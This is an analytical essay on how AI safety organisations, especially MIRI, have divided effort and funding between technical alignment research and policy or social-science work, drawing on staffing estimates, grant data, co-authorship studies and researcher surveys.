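AI will probably improve the study of institutions most where records are plentiful and results arrive quickly. It could search decades of inspection reports for signs that inspectors had grown too close to a company, or forecast how staff would respond to a new whistleblower rule, which a few companies could then test. It has much less data on treaties to halt AI, because governments have never signed one and can't run a trial on half the world's countries.

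## How have safety organisations and researchers divided their effort, and why have some changed course?

Safety organisations have had to divide their money and staff between technical alignment and social science while both were still unreliable. Some now do far more institutional work than they did ten years ago, most clearly MIRI, the institute that started the Friendly AI programme.

### How MIRI came to put policy first

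Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, described in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* how the organisation's work had changed since Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000.

| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem, then called the Friendly AI problem |
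| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Mathematical research on idealised agents, and help for alignment researchers elsewhere |
| 2017 to 2020 | Alignment research with much more engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan and writing up its views |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications first, with some research |

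The founders' first plan relied on the idea that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral, but Yudkowsky gave up that idea once he looked into the problem. When it appealed for $6 million in late 2025, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on safe AI. This account leaves out the early rush to build AI and the years of community building.

In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed" and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope for it to make it their main work. They spent the next two years looking for alternatives, and MIRI then turned to policy.

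The first was that MIRI had less hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time. Alignment research had moved slowly, both there and elsewhere, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AI with general human abilities.

The second was that it had more hope of government action. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely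 to save anyone, but it looked better to him than any other plan he knew of.

A low chance of technical success, MIRI's first reason, doesn't by itself favour policy. Suppose a good outcome requires good institutions and either a timely safety method or a halt, and that these have independent chances of 60%, 5% and zero (the numbers are invented). The chance of a good outcome is then 3%. Raising the chance of a safety method by ten percentage points would bring this to 9%, while raising the chance of a halt by the same amount instead would bring it to 8.7%. Since the two improvements help almost equally, the choice depends on which is easier to make. MIRI had made little progress in years of alignment research, while a few articles and interviews seemed to have changed what politicians were willing to discuss.

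Attention is easier to win than a treaty, however, and no government had agreed to a halt three years later.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted it to hire more people to run experiments. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards based on sound measurements, rather than a return to the old programme. MIRI took up part of this idea in 2024, when it launched a programme on technical AI governance.

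A reader made a deeper objection to MIRI's pessimism, estimating that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Late 19th-century physicists similarly spent decades searching for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Slow progress by a small, like-minded group is indeed weak evidence that a problem will stay unsolved, but it is also a poor reason to count on a breakthrough by a particular date.

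A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why MIRI, which wanted a pause, would not sponsor the research the pause was for. Someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some. The question is fair, because a pause would only postpone the danger if nobody used it for alignment research.

### Did MIRI come round to Hibbard's view?

MIRI and Bill Hibbard both ended up asking governments to control AI and the public to demand that they do, but for different reasons. Hibbard mainly feared that the owners of AI would use it against everyone else, while MIRI thinks the owners will lose control of it. On its website in 2026, MIRI described human extinction as "the default outcome" and called for people to stop developing AI until somebody has solved alignment.

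Solving alignment would therefore remove MIRI's main reason for a halt, but it would make Hibbard's worry more urgent. One commenter on the 2024 announcement, apparently from MIRI, said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they did not believe a technical solution would come too late.

MIRI also wants to stop AI research, which Hibbard thought nobody could even slow down. It wants the halt to be temporary, and wrote in its communications strategy that it would be tragic if people never built smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky think people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent, and these smarter people should then work out alignment.

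MIRI now puts institutional work ahead of technical work in both timing and budget, but as a means to a technical solution. It wants a treaty to give researchers more time to find a safety method, and it would judge the treaty a failure if they never found one.

MIRI has not turned to social science either. In its communications strategy, it assumes that politicians will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. It cited no research on legislatures to support this claim. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and build coalitions. MIRI replied that many other groups were already doing this, that audiences were tired of ordinary politics, and that a watered-down message could not win such drastic laws. It also conceded that it was hard to measure which of its articles, podcasts and interviews had any effect.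 Political scientists could help by comparing what blunt and moderate campaigns have achieved on other issues.

In 2024 MIRI was not investing in protests or grass-roots campaigns, which it thought other groups did better. By the summer of 2026 it had moved a little closer to the popular movement Hibbard wanted. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs and privacy, in the hope that people who come for those subjects will take an interest in the risk of extinction. The same newsletter advertised a protest march in San Francisco and asked readers to urge their political representatives to support an international halt. MIRI also continued its research, with six new papers on technical governance.

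Some people inside AI companies have also concluded that the conditions in which the companies operate need to change. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition in July asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. In the autumn, MIRI cited both events as signs that the public debate it wanted had begun. Like MIRI, these employees fear losing control of AI, but they see competition as part of the cause, which is closer to Hibbard's argument.

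### Where do the people and the money go?

In 2022, roughly 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical safety, which includes policy, governance and campaigning. A September 2025 estimate put the figures at about 600 and 500, so the technical share had fallen from about three quarters to just over half.

These numbers are rough. They come from a list of 113 active organisations, compiled with web searches and an AI research tool, and from guesses about how many people at each worked on safety. The list misses people in universities and companies who do safety research without calling it that, and it probably leaves out many Chinese groups. A researcher at a technical centre in Berkeley counted about 18 full-time staff where the estimate had 10. An employee at a Cambridge centre counted as having 25 non-technical staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work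 was relevant. If those two errors are typical, technical work has a larger lead than the totals suggest.

Most of the non-technical staff were not doing social science. Only 161 of 489 worked at organisations that the list classed mainly as research groups. The largest employer was the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50. Some organisations classed under governance also do research, so 161 undercounts the researchers. But many of the researchers are lawyers, philosophers or computer scientists, and there seems to be no count of how many are sociologists.

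The field has kept growing, but it is still small compared with the industry it studies. Training programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, although many of them will not find jobs in the field. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but the post gives no separate figure for governance.

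Its biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving co-wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in 2019, but the grant is for alignment research.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, whose rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and includes about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation that also covers biological and computer security. The bulletin leaves governments and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams out of its main table. It also doesn't divide the money into technical and institutional work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorted 89 organisations based on their websites, found that 86% of the roughly $34 million recommended by the Survival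 and Flourishing Fund that year was for AI, but it doesn't make that division either.

Several smaller funders favour work on institutions. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, lists off-switches, liability laws and certificates for data centres among his priorities. The Astralis Foundation funds work on international cooperation in Asia and governance in Europe, and hoped to reach about $100 million in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in September, invites proposals on concentrated power, international agreements and AI's gradual effects on how people behave, which is clearly a subject for social science.

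*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) uses a database of individual grants to separate funding for governance from funding for technical safety. It found that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. But this 46-fold rise depends heavily on the years chosen. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That grant alone was three times the governance total for 2023. A few large donors can quickly change the balance between fields, so a single year's figures are weak evidence of a lasting preference.

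These counts weaken the argument that the next grant should go to work on institutions because almost nobody does it. That premise was much truer in 2013, and it may still hold for particular questions, such as how staff inside AI companies decide whether to report a danger.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

The researchers who know most about AI and society often belong to AI ethics, a separate community from AI safety. They study unfair decisions, surveillance and accountability in systems already in use, and draw on fields such as critical theory and the sociology of technology. Safety researchers have concentrated on keeping control of more powerful systems.

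Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Only 609, or 9.5%, used keywords from both.

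They then linked authors who had written together. By their main measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. A chain of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

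The communities are clearly separate, but some of the more dramatic findings are weaker than they look. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields, so contact seems to depend on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this would happen in any network with a few very prolific authors. The network also leaves out everyone with only one paper, and 51% of the 4,564 remaining authors had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that the separation is far from complete.

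Specialists in most subjects write mainly with one another, and the study includes no comparison with other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as two branches of medicine. Researchers can also learn from another field without writing joint papers. A safety researcher could, for example, read a great deal of sociology.

Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that may keep the communities apart. Ethics researchers say that a focus on speculative disasters takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers say that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. These complaints resemble the older dispute over Friendly AI, in which Hibbard wanted to know who would control the machines and Yudkowsky wanted instructions that would work.

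Roytburg and Miller propose bringing the fields together through shared tests, such as one that checks whether a model both resists misuse and treats groups fairly. They also want conferences to hold sessions for papers written jointly by technical and social scientists. Under these proposals, the two groups would work together, with neither going first.

### Which failures do researchers fear?

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The median answers were a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse because people had done too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The higher figure for the second question suggests that some respondents expected accidents that more research would not prevent,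 for example because a developer ignored a known method. Bensinger did not ask about AI that does exactly what a tyrant wants, so his results can't be used to compare technical risk with political risk.

A much larger survey in late 2023 did cover political risk. Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Large majorities saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in the spread of false information (86%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%) and worsening economic inequality (71%). The median respondent gave about a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. People can reasonably worry more about a likely harm than about an unlikely catastrophe, so these answers don't show which problem should get more funding.

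In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But the survey's examples of such research included both policy and technical work, so respondents who wanted more political scientists could give the same answer as those who wanted more mathematicians. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. This came closer to asking what to fund, but most of the areas were technical.

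None of these surveys asked people to divide a fixed budget between alignment and research on institutions. Even if one did, respondents would probably favour the kind of work they knew best.

### Should social scientists change jobs?

Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, spent several years trying to work out what social scientists who worry about AI should do. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gates (2022) concluded that most of them should do something other than social science.

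Gates thought readers had misunderstood the title of Irving and Askell's paper. The jobs the paper described were for people with doctorates who could program, analyse data and run large experiments alongside machine-learning researchers. Gates guessed that there were zero to two such openings a year. One applicant for a DeepMind post helping with human experiments reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding, but not research on people. An economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would have had little chance of being hired.

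Another possibility was to study the AI field itself, for example by surveying researchers about risk. Gates had done this and guessed that 5 to 20 people were doing it well, but doubted that there was useful work for 30 more. Gates therefore advised learning technical research if possible, and otherwise considering governance, operations or recruiting, but warned that recruiting achieves nothing unless some of the recruits eventually do the work.

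This argument is about jobs, and Gates's favourite criticism of it was that it "conflates job security with true demand". If funders have wrongly neglected social science, there will be few jobs in it however useful it is, so people who think social science should come first would expect the shortage Gates found.

Some readers thought Gates had also underestimated the demand. One imagined that universities, governments and companies might use more than 5,000 social scientists on AI safety over 30 years. Another, who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government, found the sociologists on those teams "massively useful" and thought too few sociologists also understood AI. A third was studying how the supply of talented researchers affects technological progress at big companies, and thought an economist would have done the work much faster. When Gates asked for more examples,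 this reader accepted that general skills probably mattered more than a particular degree.

The jobs these readers described were mostly in governance, which had perhaps five times as many jobs in 2025 as in 2022. These jobs can be hard to find because employers often hire through personal contacts and some of the work is secret.

Gates's advice still makes sense for a graduate who needs a salary this year, but a foundation can create the jobs itself. Fifty social scientists at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety, security and training in 2026.
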